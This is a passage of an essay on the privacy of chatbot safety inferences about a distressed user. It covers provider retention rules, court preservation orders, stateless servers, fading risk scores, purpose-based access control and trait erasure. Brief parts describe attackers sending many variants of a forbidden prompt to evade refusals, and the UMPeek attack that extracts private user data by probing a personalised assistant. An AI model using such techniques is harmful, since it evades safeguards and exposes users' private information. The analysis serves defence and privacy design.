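Some of these traces already exist. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* lists "model thinking steps" among the information the company collects. When OpenAI detects plans to harm others in a conversation, it sends the conversation to its reviewers through specialised pipelines. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* warns business customers that backups may hold certain deleted files for up to 30 more days.

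A provider can avoid most of these traces by keeping scores out of its logs, clearing its caches quickly and sending every message to the same model. It can't remove the trace in the reply without making the inference useless, though a change of tone reveals much less than a helpline number. Ephemeral classification therefore suits only actions that are finished when the user has read the reply, which excludes bans because they have to be recorded.

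### What providers keep now

The seven-year limit on keeping safety scores that Christakis found is Anthropic's. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, it applies to chats that its automated systems flag as breaking its usage policy. The three-year limit on keeping human-reviewed chats, which Christakis also found, is Google's, and it applies even if the user has deleted the chat.

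| Service | Chat that the user deletes | What can last longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Gone within 30 days | Copies already separated from the account, and anything OpenAI must keep for security or legal reasons |
| Claude, consumer plans | Gone within 30 days | For flagged chats, the text for up to 2 years and the scores for up to 7 |
| Gemini | Gone from the user's activity; undeleted chats expire after 18 months by default | Chats that people have reviewed, for up to 3 years |

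Karin broke no rule, so Anthropic's seven-year retention period for scores shouldn't apply to her, and its page gives no period for the flag that brings up a helpline banner. For users whom the seven-year period does cover, Anthropic may, oddly, delete the text after two years but keep the score for another five, when nobody can check it against what the user wrote.

### What a temporary chat deletes

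Most of these services also offer a mode called temporary, incognito or private. In ChatGPT, a temporary chat stays out of the user's history, creates no memories and isn't used to train models. But OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the company may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety. The chat can also draw on existing memories unless the user turns personalisation off before the first message.

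Even with memory and personalisation off, ChatGPT may use limited information from earlier conversations in rare, high-risk situations. Karin could therefore open a temporary chat to start afresh and still get an answer influenced by what the system inferred about her last week. That might save her life, but most people would not expect it from a chat labelled "temporary".

Google keeps temporary chats for 72 hours and may still have people read them to protect its users and the public. If a user who has turned off activity saving sends feedback on a reply, Google can keep the feedback and the associated conversations for up to three years, disconnected from the account. For business customers, Anthropic deletes incognito chats within 30 days unless it has flagged them. Christakis notes that Grok's private chats also have a 30-day deletion window.

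All these modes reduce how long the text is kept, but none guarantees that the system will draw no inferences from it, or that it will discard any inferences once the reply is finished.

### How a court stopped OpenAI from deleting

The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI and Microsoft for training AI on their articles, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence. In January 2025, the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, refused to make OpenAI preserve everything. She asked whether it could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May, OpenAI still hadn't told her whether it would. She then ordered it to preserve all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it (Wang, 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

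The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and most developers who build on OpenAI's models. Lubbe and Epstein (2025) report in *Young People Are Using ChatGPT for Therapy* that it also covered temporary chats, and they worry about the risk to survivors of sexual assault. In their hypothetical example, a survivor asks a chatbot whether what happened to her counted as assault, and a defence lawyer later uses the question to cast doubt on her account. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) states that only a small, audited legal and security team could open the preserved data.

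OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement between the parties. The company still has to keep what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, as MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports. If Karin deleted a chat that summer, OpenAI kept it a few months longer than she had been promised, but no longer has to hold it for this case.

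On 5 January 2026, a district judge upheld the orders to hand over the 20 million de-identified conversations mentioned earlier, according to National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). In July, the news organisations asked for sanctions against OpenAI. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports that they accused it of deleting conversation logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them. A lawyer for several of the newspapers called this "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Deletion that protects users' privacy can therefore look to a litigant like an attempt to hide evidence.

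The order did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or replies. This is good evidence that not recording something protects it better than promising to delete it. But the protection isn't absolute. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), a California federal court treated data that passed briefly through a website's working memory as evidence, and ordered the site to start recording it. A court could try the same with Karin's scores.

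### Servers that can't remember

Customers have no direct way to check a promise of zero retention. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024 for requests too demanding for an iPhone, lets outsiders check much more. It is stateless, meaning that a server keeps nothing from one request to the next.

In Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the phone encrypts each request so that only approved servers can read it. The server computes the answer and deletes the data after replying. It has no general-purpose logging and no remote login that would let Apple's staff look inside. Apple publishes the software in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. Before the phone sends anything, the server has to prove, using hardware-protected keys, that it is running a version from that log. Researchers can download the software and look for places where it might keep data. In 2025, Meta announced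 a comparable system for WhatsApp, called Private Processing, and Google announced one called Private AI Compute.

An outsider can therefore check which program handles a request and whether that program is written to keep no record, but must still trust the hardware. In 2025, academic researchers extracted secret keys from comparable Intel and AMD systems with equipment costing under $1,000, though they needed physical access to the machine. These checks also don't show whether a detector is accurate or what happens to a reply after it leaves the server.

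A chatbot on such a server could not store Karin's conversation there, so her phone would have to keep it and send it again with each message. This would also make it much harder to repeat the inference, because the provider would no longer hold the text.

A small detector could run on the phone itself. Apple's Communication Safety feature already does this. It checks images on a child's device for nudity and blurs them without sending Apple the results. A suicide detector could bring up a helpline number in the same way. But a model small enough for a phone may well be worse at detecting hints like Karin's, and running it there offers little protection from a controlling partner who looks through the phone.

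Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects, which would rule out training and advertising, keep personalisation separate, limit retention strictly, minimise human review and use encryption. It is meant to replace promises with technical constraints. Karin would have to choose this mode, and she might not have done so at first, when she only wanted to sleep. If the provider recorded that she had opened a mode labelled "Health & Wellbeing", that record would be a small clue about her.

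### A moment's processing is still processing

Data protection law still applies to ephemeral classification. The GDPR's definition of processing sets no minimum duration. In *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2019), police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist and almost immediately deleted the data of people who didn't match. The English High Court still held that the police had processed sensitive data about everyone they scanned.

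Karin's provider therefore still needs an exception under Article 9 to score her messages, even if the score lasts for a fifth of a second. Keeping no record of the score helps the provider comply with storage limitation and makes incompatible reuse less likely, but it also prevents Karin from using her right of access to find out what was inferred about her. If she asks the next day, the provider can truthfully answer that it holds nothing.

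### Danger that builds over weeks

The main objection to ephemeral classification is that a detector without a memory can't detect danger that develops slowly. In *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues describe a minority of chatbot users who drift over days or weeks towards delusions or a suicidal crisis. Most safety tests score a single reply or the end of a short script, while harmful spirals often run to hundreds of exchanges. Morrin and colleagues are criticising tests, but a detector that keeps no record between conversations has much the same weakness.

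How much the detector misses depends on how Karin uses the chatbot. If she writes everything in one long conversation, the detector can reread it all each time without storing a score. If she opens a new chat for each task, it processes a question about pensions on Tuesday separately from one about a cat on Friday. Even access to the full text isn't always enough. Morrin and colleagues cite a 40-turn test in which an August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer good replies about suicide and self-harm as the conversation grew, although OpenAI's October version was steadier.

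OpenAI has since added "safety summaries" to ChatGPT, according to *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). These are short factual notes that a model writes about earlier signs of suicide risk, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI says it keeps them for "a limited time" but does not say how long.

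In staged tests across several conversations, the summaries improved safe responses by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so it is hard to tell how many dangerous replies remain. The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contained mistakes. A safety summary labels the user in a sentence, and a false one could affect Karin's conversations until it expires.

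Anthropic has made a similar argument about misuse. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks become visible only across many requests, for example when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt hoping that one will work. Since 9 June 2026, organisations have therefore been unable to use Anthropic's most capable models with zero retention, and the company keeps their prompts and outputs for 30 days. The argument for keeping records is stronger here than for Karin, because the attacker is trying to avoid detection and the records mainly protect other people.

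### A score that fades

A provider could compromise by keeping one number per user and letting it fade. Each day, the system takes 80% of yesterday's score and adds today's signal:

*s*(*t*) = 0.8 *s*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*)

Here *x*(*t*) is the strength of the signs on day *t*, and *s*(*t*) is the running score. A signal loses half its weight in about three days, and about 4% (0.8<sup>14</sup>) remains after 14 days.

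Suppose Karin's signals are 0.2 on day 1 (sleep), 0.2 on day 4 (the handover note), 0.3 on day 8 (the pension), 0.3 on day 11 (the cat) and 0.5 on day 14 (not planning ahead). None of them reaches the helpline threshold of 0.7. The running score is 0.52 on day 11 and fades to 0.26 by day 14, when the new signal raises it to 0.76 and the chatbot shows her the helpline number. A detector that starts afresh in every chat would not have shown it.

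The fading score fails if her decline is slower. If the same signals are spread over 40 days, with gaps three times as long, the score on the last day is only 0.55. The method also raises false alarms about people who are habitually gloomy. Someone who makes a mild joke about death every day, worth 0.15 each time, passes 0.7 on the thirteenth day.

Slower fading doesn't solve both problems. If the system keeps 90% of the score each day, Karin's score reaches only 0.67 during her slow decline, which is still below the threshold, while the joker's score passes it after six days.

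A single number reveals less than a written note, which also makes it less useful. A score of 0.5 could come from one worrying remark today or an explicit statement three days ago, and nobody can tell which from the number alone. If Karin had said that she wanted to die and later asked an ordinary question about her prescription, a safety summary could connect the two, but the score would show only that something had been wrong.

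This protection depends on overwriting the old score. If the provider keeps the scores from two consecutive days, anyone can recover the second day's signal by subtracting 80% of the first score from the second. Daily backups would therefore make the whole history recoverable. The provider should also delete scores below a cut-off such as 0.05, because a fading score never reaches zero.

The score is a label about Karin's health for as long as it exists. The strict rule would allow it only if the provider had stated from the start that it makes this inference to decide how to answer her over the next two weeks. Storing the score on her phone would keep it out of the provider's databases, and the phone could send it with each message.

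### Errors that nobody can check

Records can also protect users, and discarding them can help a company avoid questions about what it knew. In their complaint, Adam Raine's parents use OpenAI's own flags to argue that the company knew he was in danger. If OpenAI had discarded every score, his parents would still have had the conversations, but the company could have claimed that its systems detected nothing.

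How much this matters depends on what the company does with the inference. If the chatbot gives Karin a needlessly gentle answer, she can tell it that she is fine and move on. That would not be enough to contest a ban or a police visit, but those actions should leave records anyway. A detector that consistently fails some group of users is a harder problem, because deleting each score also deletes the evidence of the mistake.

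A detector that keeps no records can still be tested on invented conversations, which contain nobody's secrets and which outsiders can reuse to repeat the test. Morrin and colleagues describe an automated audit called SIM-VAIL, which pairs five kinds of psychiatric vulnerability with six things a user may want, such as approval for a delusion or help in playing down symptoms. It scores the resulting 30 scenarios turn by turn. Tests like this can find gross failures before anyone gets hurt. But developers may train on a fixed set of tests until it no longer measures much, and an invented user has no real state of mind against which to check the detector's inference. Morrin and colleagues add that the patients at highest risk are sometimes those who say the least.

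The provider could get more realistic evidence by keeping scores only for users who have agreed to a check. Morrin and colleagues also want patients to be able to donate transcripts that researchers can link to hospital admissions and other outcomes. Those links would show whether the people a detector flagged came to harm, which reviewers can't tell from the transcripts alone. But guarded people are less likely to agree, and even a large sample would include few people at risk. At the rate in the earlier example, 10,000 randomly chosen users would include about 15. If the detector caught 13 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere between 62% and 96%.

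A running total of flags, like the count of referrals that California requires, needs no stored scores. If flags halve on the day of a software update, engineers know that something has probably broken, but they can't tell from a total whether the flags were right.

A company can also record what its staff do without recording what the detector concluded. Anthropic records every instance of human access to the 30-day data in a log that its reviewers can't alter. An auditor could use such a log to catch an employee who reads conversations out of curiosity, but not to find the detector's mistakes.

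Karin can't learn from any of these methods why she got a particular answer. To make that possible, the provider could archive each version of its detector with its thresholds and discard only the scores. She could then challenge a reply by submitting her own copy of the conversation for the same version to score again. The provider might need to have digitally signed the conversation at the time so that it could check whether she had edited it. But she would first have to suspect that the system had classified her, and although a helpline number might make her wonder, a slightly colder answer would give her no reason to ask.

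## Enforcing a purpose on inferences that are kept

A provider that discards every inference may miss a user's slow decline, and it can't keep a ban in force without a record. If it keeps an inference as a label, it can store the permitted purpose with the label and have software check every request for the label against that purpose. Computer scientists have designed such checks since the early 2000s, and Meta now runs them on a very large scale. The checks can restrict a label to its purpose fairly well, but they don't stop another program from making the same inference from the same conversation.

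### A purpose stored with the data

In *Hippocratic Databases*, Agrawal, Kiernan and colleagues (2002) proposed databases that would keep personal information confidential, much as a doctor would. Such a database would store each record with the purposes for which the company collected it, and would run only queries consistent with those purposes.

Their example is an invented online bookseller called Mississippi. One table lists, for each purpose and each kind of data, which outsiders may receive the data and how long Mississippi may keep it. Another lists which programs may read the data. Mississippi keeps a customer's card details for one month to complete a purchase, and the program that charges the card can read them but the shipping program can't. It may keep the customer's past orders for ten years to recommend books.

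The design fails if the purposes are too coarse. Suppose a customer, Bob, gives his work number so that the shop can contact him, but accepts telemarketing calls only at home. If the database records only that Bob accepts telemarketing, a telemarketing query can still fetch his work number. Agrawal and colleagues suggest splitting the purpose in two. A purpose as broad as "to keep users safe" also needs to be split.

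Later researchers developed this idea into purpose-based access control. Each piece of data carries a list of allowed purposes and a list of prohibited ones. Every request includes a purpose, and the software checks it against both lists. *A conditional purpose-based access control model with dynamic roles* (Kabir, Wang and Bertino, 2011) added conditional purposes, for which the system releases data only if certain conditions hold. A provider could express all three candidate rules this way. The strict rule gives a label one allowed purpose, the compatibility rule adds some conditional ones, and the prohibited-use rule needs only the list of prohibited purposes.

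### One label, four requests

Suppose the detector attaches the label "possible self-harm, purpose: response" to Karin's account, and four parts of the company ask for it.

| Who asks | Stated purpose | What the check returns | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply system | Response | The label | The chatbot answers gently |
| Ad system | Advertising | A refusal | It chooses an advertisement without the label |
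| Memory system | Personalisation | A refusal | It can't save the label for later conversations |
| Investigator | Safety investigation | A refusal, unless the label also lists this as a conditional purpose and the conditions hold | If so, the investigator sees the label and the system logs the request |

The check is useless if a program can declare any purpose, because the ad system could then request the label "for response". The provider therefore has to verify which program is making the request and restrict each program to a fixed set of purposes.

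Even an honest request can lead to misuse. For example, the reply system may read the label properly and then write "user in crisis" to an error log that the ad system can read. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes short-lived certificates that restrict an AI agent to actions the user's current request justifies. It describes a similar limit, which is that such a certificate does not prove that every later use of the data fits the purpose.

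*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (2026) calls reuse for an undeclared purpose "purpose laundering". It describes a monitor that checks an agent's actions as they happen against declared purposes, the data each purpose needs, and earlier events. For example, it checks that the user has consented before any marketing action that requires consent. The monitor could catch an agent that read Karin's label in order to reply and then passed it to a marketing tool, if someone had correctly recorded what each action was for.

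### Purposes that follow the data

To prevent leaks through error logs and similar routes, everything a program computes from a label must carry the label's purpose too. Information-flow control does this by marking data and copying the marks to anything computed from that data.

Meta's version, Policy Zones, replaced access lists and checks at individual points in the company's code. Meta (2024) says these required a separate dataset for each purpose and frequent audits, and did not scale. In Meta's example, engineers may use data about bananas for smoothies and fruit baskets but not for banana bread. They mark the data, and a program that reads it can then write only to places with the same mark. At first the system only logs violations. Once engineers have dealt with these, it blocks new ones.

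According to Meta (2025), Policy Zones analyses tens of millions of data flows a day in the company's data warehouse. Its basic rule is that derived data must be at least as restricted as their source. Meta applies this rule to information about messages, such as delivery times, and to the spam filters it trains on that information. A trained model can therefore be limited to a purpose too, as Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want, though here Meta chooses the purpose.

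If *A*(*x*) is the set of purposes allowed for *x*, anything computed from *x* and *y* may serve only the purposes allowed for both:

*A*(*z*) = *A*(*x*) ∩ *A*(*y*)

*Flowsh* (2026), which applies information-flow control to AI agents, limits the readers of combined data to those who may read every source. If A, B and C may read one source and B, C and D another, only B and C may read what comes from both. The same calculation works for purposes. If the provider may use Karin's messages for response and memory, but her label only for response, it may use a summary based on both only for response.

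This calculation also applies to the harmless signal that tells the ad system to show no advertisement under a gentle reply. The signal comes from the label, so the software would block it. The provider has to write an exception, which security researchers call declassification. The exception would cover only the yes or no the ad system needs.

Language models make such tracking much harder because any word in a reply may depend on anything the model has read. Once the chatbot reads Karin's label, the software has to treat everything the chatbot writes afterwards as derived from the label, including a table of pension options. The software then can't even save the fact that she likes short emails. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion". Every piece of data eventually carries every mark, so the marks no longer distinguish anything. The paper suggests marks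 that estimate how much each output reveals about each source, but these wouldn't give the provider a guarantee.

Another solution is to divide the work between two models. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes how two systems from 2025, CaMeL and FIDES, keep untrusted text away from the model that plans an agent's actions. A provider could similarly have one model draft the reply to Karin and another read the label and soften the draft. The first model could still write ordinary memory entries, as long as it never received the softened version.

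Engineers at Meta limit the spread of marks by reclassifying a data flow, which means declaring that it no longer carries the restricted information. Reclassification is necessary, but a mistake removes the protection from everything further along the flow. *Policy Zones*, a talk by a Meta engineer (Waye, 2025), lists reclassification and translating privacy rules into code among the main challenges. Meta took years to fit the technology to its systems, so a small chatbot company probably couldn't copy it quickly.

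Much of the work on agents also aims to stop outside attackers rather than misuse by the provider. *Flowsh* discusses a policy that lets data reach unauthorised readers if the system can guarantee that no attacker influenced the release. That may be sensible protection against thieves, but Karin also needs protection from the provider's own advertising department, which can get her data without an attack.

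### Drawing the inference again

If the ad system can read Karin's stored conversation, it doesn't need the label. It can prompt a language model to judge whether she seems distressed and get a new answer with no purpose attached. The check on the old label never runs because the system never requests that label.

A stored conversation can also reveal more as models improve. In *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026), two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, read the records of support conversations. Both inferred more about the users than the support models had, whether or not the support models had used memory. An instruction governing the support models' replies mostly kept leakage close to the level without memory. But for two of the support models, leakage was still 51% and 55% when those two models read the records, and 56% to 60% when the stronger models did.

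Deleting the conversation is the surest remedy. If the provider keeps it, the rule on labels must be paired with a rule on either who may read the transcript or who may draw inferences from it.

A rule on inferring would require the provider to register every detector and prompt used to look for signs of illness, state the purpose of each, and block any that are unregistered. Meta already does something similar by linking training jobs to a "model type" with a defined business purpose. Registration works for a program built to find suicidal users, but it works badly for an ad system that learns who buys sleep remedies without labelling anyone as ill.

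For such systems, the provider needs to restrict access to the transcripts themselves. It could give the ad system only a topic from a fixed list, such as "bedding" or "travel", and leave sensitive topics off the list. The pillow maker could still advertise to Karin when she asked about pillows, but the ad system would not receive her remark about not planning ahead. The provider would also have to withhold the time of her message and her past topics, or the system could combine them to reach much the same conclusion.

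### Keys, instructions and erased traits

A provider can enforce a rule on transcripts by encrypting them and giving only the reply system the key, so an ad program that copied the files would get unreadable text. Sorting a chatbot's memories by subject protects them less, because the model may still receive all of them. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026), which tests this kind of sorting, distinguishes it from systems that use access controls to separate private and shared memories.

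Encryption doesn't hide what the reply system reveals through its behaviour. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called UMPeek, which sends a personalised assistant a series of questions, each adapted to test a guess about the user. The attack recovered private information from the assistant's choices without access to the stored records, and it still worked when the researchers added defences to the replies. An ad system that could question Karin's assistant might learn about her the same way, so the provider has to block that route too.

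Telling a model to ignore a trait takes less work but is unreliable. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) wrote matched conversations that differed only in hints about the user's race, gender or age, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or playground games. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. The hints often changed the recommendations, although the user never stated the trait. On one model, Mistral-7B, an instruction to ignore demographics sometimes moved the recommendations further toward what the hint suggested.

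Yan and colleagues also changed the models' activations. They averaged the difference between the activations for hinted and neutral conversations, then removed that component as the model answered. On another model, Qwen3-8B, this worked up to 9.2 times as well as the instruction. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points across the three models tested, even at the strongest setting.

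Removing one trait without affecting another was harder. The share of films associated with the target trait fell significantly in seven of the 18 settings with two kinds of hint, and the other trait's share stayed the same in only three of those seven. In the best case, films associated with gender fell by 17 percentage points while those associated with race hardly changed. Yan and colleagues did not test whether a probe could still find the trait after the removal, so the models may have kept the trait but stopped showing it.

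Someone who trains a model never to mention distress has the same problem, because the model may still estimate it. If the training did remove the estimate, the chatbot could no longer answer Karin with care. Yan and colleagues similarly warn that removing signs of age could take away useful protections for children. Erasing distress from the data sent to the ad system therefore makes more sense than erasing it from the model that writes the replies.

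Older methods of erasing a trait remove it only from the view of linear probes, and a more complex classifier can often recover it. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, trained a program to turn a model's representation of a text, *x*, into an erased version, *z*. A second program tries to rebuild *x* from *z* and the trait, *c*. Training minimises

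error in rebuilding *x* + λ × statistical dependence between *z* and *c*

The error term preserves everything except the trait, which the dependence term removes. A larger λ removes more of the trait but usually also loses more of the other information. If the rebuilding were perfect and *z* were fully independent of *c*, no classifier could recover the trait from *z*.

Simai and colleagues tested this on short biographies, trying to hide gender while preserving profession. Using representations from the language model BERT, a classifier guessed gender correctly about 56% of the time, roughly chance, and profession about 74% of the time. With the best earlier method, profession accuracy was only 61% at the same level of erasure. With a Llama model, profession accuracy rose to about 81%, but gender accuracy also rose, to about 63%.

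The guarantee assumes that the trait is independent of everything worth preserving. That assumption fits Karin's distress poorly, because the distress shows in her sleeping badly and giving away the cat. Erasing all trace of the distress would also erase some of what she said. The method protects nothing if the ad system can read the original text. The tests covered gender and race but not mental health.

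### Testing what comes out

An auditor can test whether a system uses a trait without knowing how the system works inside. Suppose the auditor writes 1,000 pairs of conversations about pillows that differ only in signs of distress. If an advertisement for a sleep remedy appears in 120 of the distressed versions and 80 of the neutral ones, the rates differ by 4 percentage points. Chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 1.3 points, so this is good evidence that the signs of distress affected the choice of advertisement.

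A difference in the advertisements is weaker evidence that the system inferred distress, because an advertisement may simply match a word. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their hints also changed the subject matter. The auditor can reduce this problem by using many different signs, including some unrelated to sleep. Finding no difference would also apply only to the advertisements tested, not to a list that the company might sell next year.

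Other tests examine what a message reveals to its recipient. In *InferPriv* (2026), a model sees only a message an assistant wrote for a user and gets up to three guesses at the user's private traits. A provider could run this test on Karin's job application before she sends it. If the model guessed a mental health crisis from "a calmer position after a difficult period", the assistant could rewrite the sentence. But the test would itself draw a sensitive inference, so it would need its own purpose.

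### Sealed Mode and health areas

Christakis proposes a Sealed Mode for subjects such as health. With the user's permission, it could keep a profile of conditions, medicines and allergies that the user could view and delete. The rest of the chatbot could not use this profile. Staff would not read random samples of these conversations, though automated checks could still refer a serious emergency to a person.

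Christakis would have the sealed part refuse or redirect unrelated requests, to stop people from using it to hide abuse. This is reasonable, but Karin would have to go back to the ordinary chatbot for her handover note and her pension question. Sealed Mode would protect what she knowingly disclosed about her health much better than what a system inferred from her work.

OpenAI announced a separate health area in ChatGPT in January 2026 (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, 2026) and released it to American users in July (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026). These users can connect their medical records and Apple Health. If someone asks a health question in an ordinary chat, ChatGPT may offer to move the conversation to the health area, which means it has already classified the question as health-related.

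OpenAI's documents differ on whether it trains models on health data. A help page states that the company does not train its foundation models on health conversations, memories or files. The health privacy policy rules out training those models on data synced from connected accounts, but if the user's settings permit, it allows the company to improve its models using conversations that refer to these data and "content derived from" the data. Neither page is dated, so they may describe different versions. Still, the policy treats a conclusion drawn from a medical record less strictly than the record itself, which is the opposite of Meta's rule for derived data.

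| Protection | Sealed Mode, as proposed | Health in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Separation from other chats | By design, with separate encrypted storage and its own access controls | A separate area, but users must trust OpenAI about which internal systems can read it |
| No training | A rule, with narrow safety exceptions, that separate keys could help enforce | A promise whose scope differs between documents |
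| No advertising | A rule that separate keys could help enforce | A promise |
| Limits on human reading | Temporary access for staff and a log they can't alter, plus rules on when they may look | OpenAI may review content |

A privacy lawyer quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* (2026) points out that each company sets its own rules for such data. The FTC may still act against a company that breaks a published promise, as it did against BetterHelp, but usually only after someone discovers the broken promise.

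### What an auditor can check

Agrawal and colleagues wanted people to be able to verify for themselves that a database followed its own rules. More than twenty years later, chatbot users still can't. Karin can see a settings page, but she can't see when programs request her label.

An auditor with access to the provider's systems could plant a label on an invented account, request it for advertising and confirm that the system refuses. They could also read the list of allowed purposes and compare the log of requests with the programs that use the data. The log should identify labels by code, because naming them would create another list of people in distress. If stateless servers process the conversations, outsiders can also confirm which software those servers are running.

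The hardest thing to check is that no other copy of the label exists. Even a perfect log of requests for the label would not show that an engineer had exported the transcripts and run a different detector on them. Auditors therefore need a complete list of the systems that can read conversations, including those the main checks do not cover. Meta acknowledged in 2024 that some of its systems did not yet have Policy Zones and still relied on the older kind of check.

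Christakis considers several forms of oversight for Sealed Mode. A company could vouch for itself, which is quick but hard for others to verify. It could follow a technical standard, which auditors could check but which might take years to write. A regulator could certify it, perhaps under Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR, though certification may not keep up with changes to the product. Whichever form regulators choose, they would need to repeat the audit when the company changed its models or purposes.

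The company can also change the rules the software enforces. Meta limits who may create its marks, attach them to data or remove them. But its engineers can reclassify a data flow, and those who set up a training job can override the mark the system inferred. If Karin's provider added "product development" to the purposes allowed for every self-harm label, each later request for that purpose would pass the check, and the log would show no violation.

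A safer design would fix a label's purposes when the detector creates it. Someone outside the teams that want the data would have to approve any later change, and a tamper-proof log would record it. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) has a stricter rule for AI agents, under which a restricted record can reach a new recipient only after the person it concerns has consented. But asking Karin for consent would reveal to her what the system had inferred.
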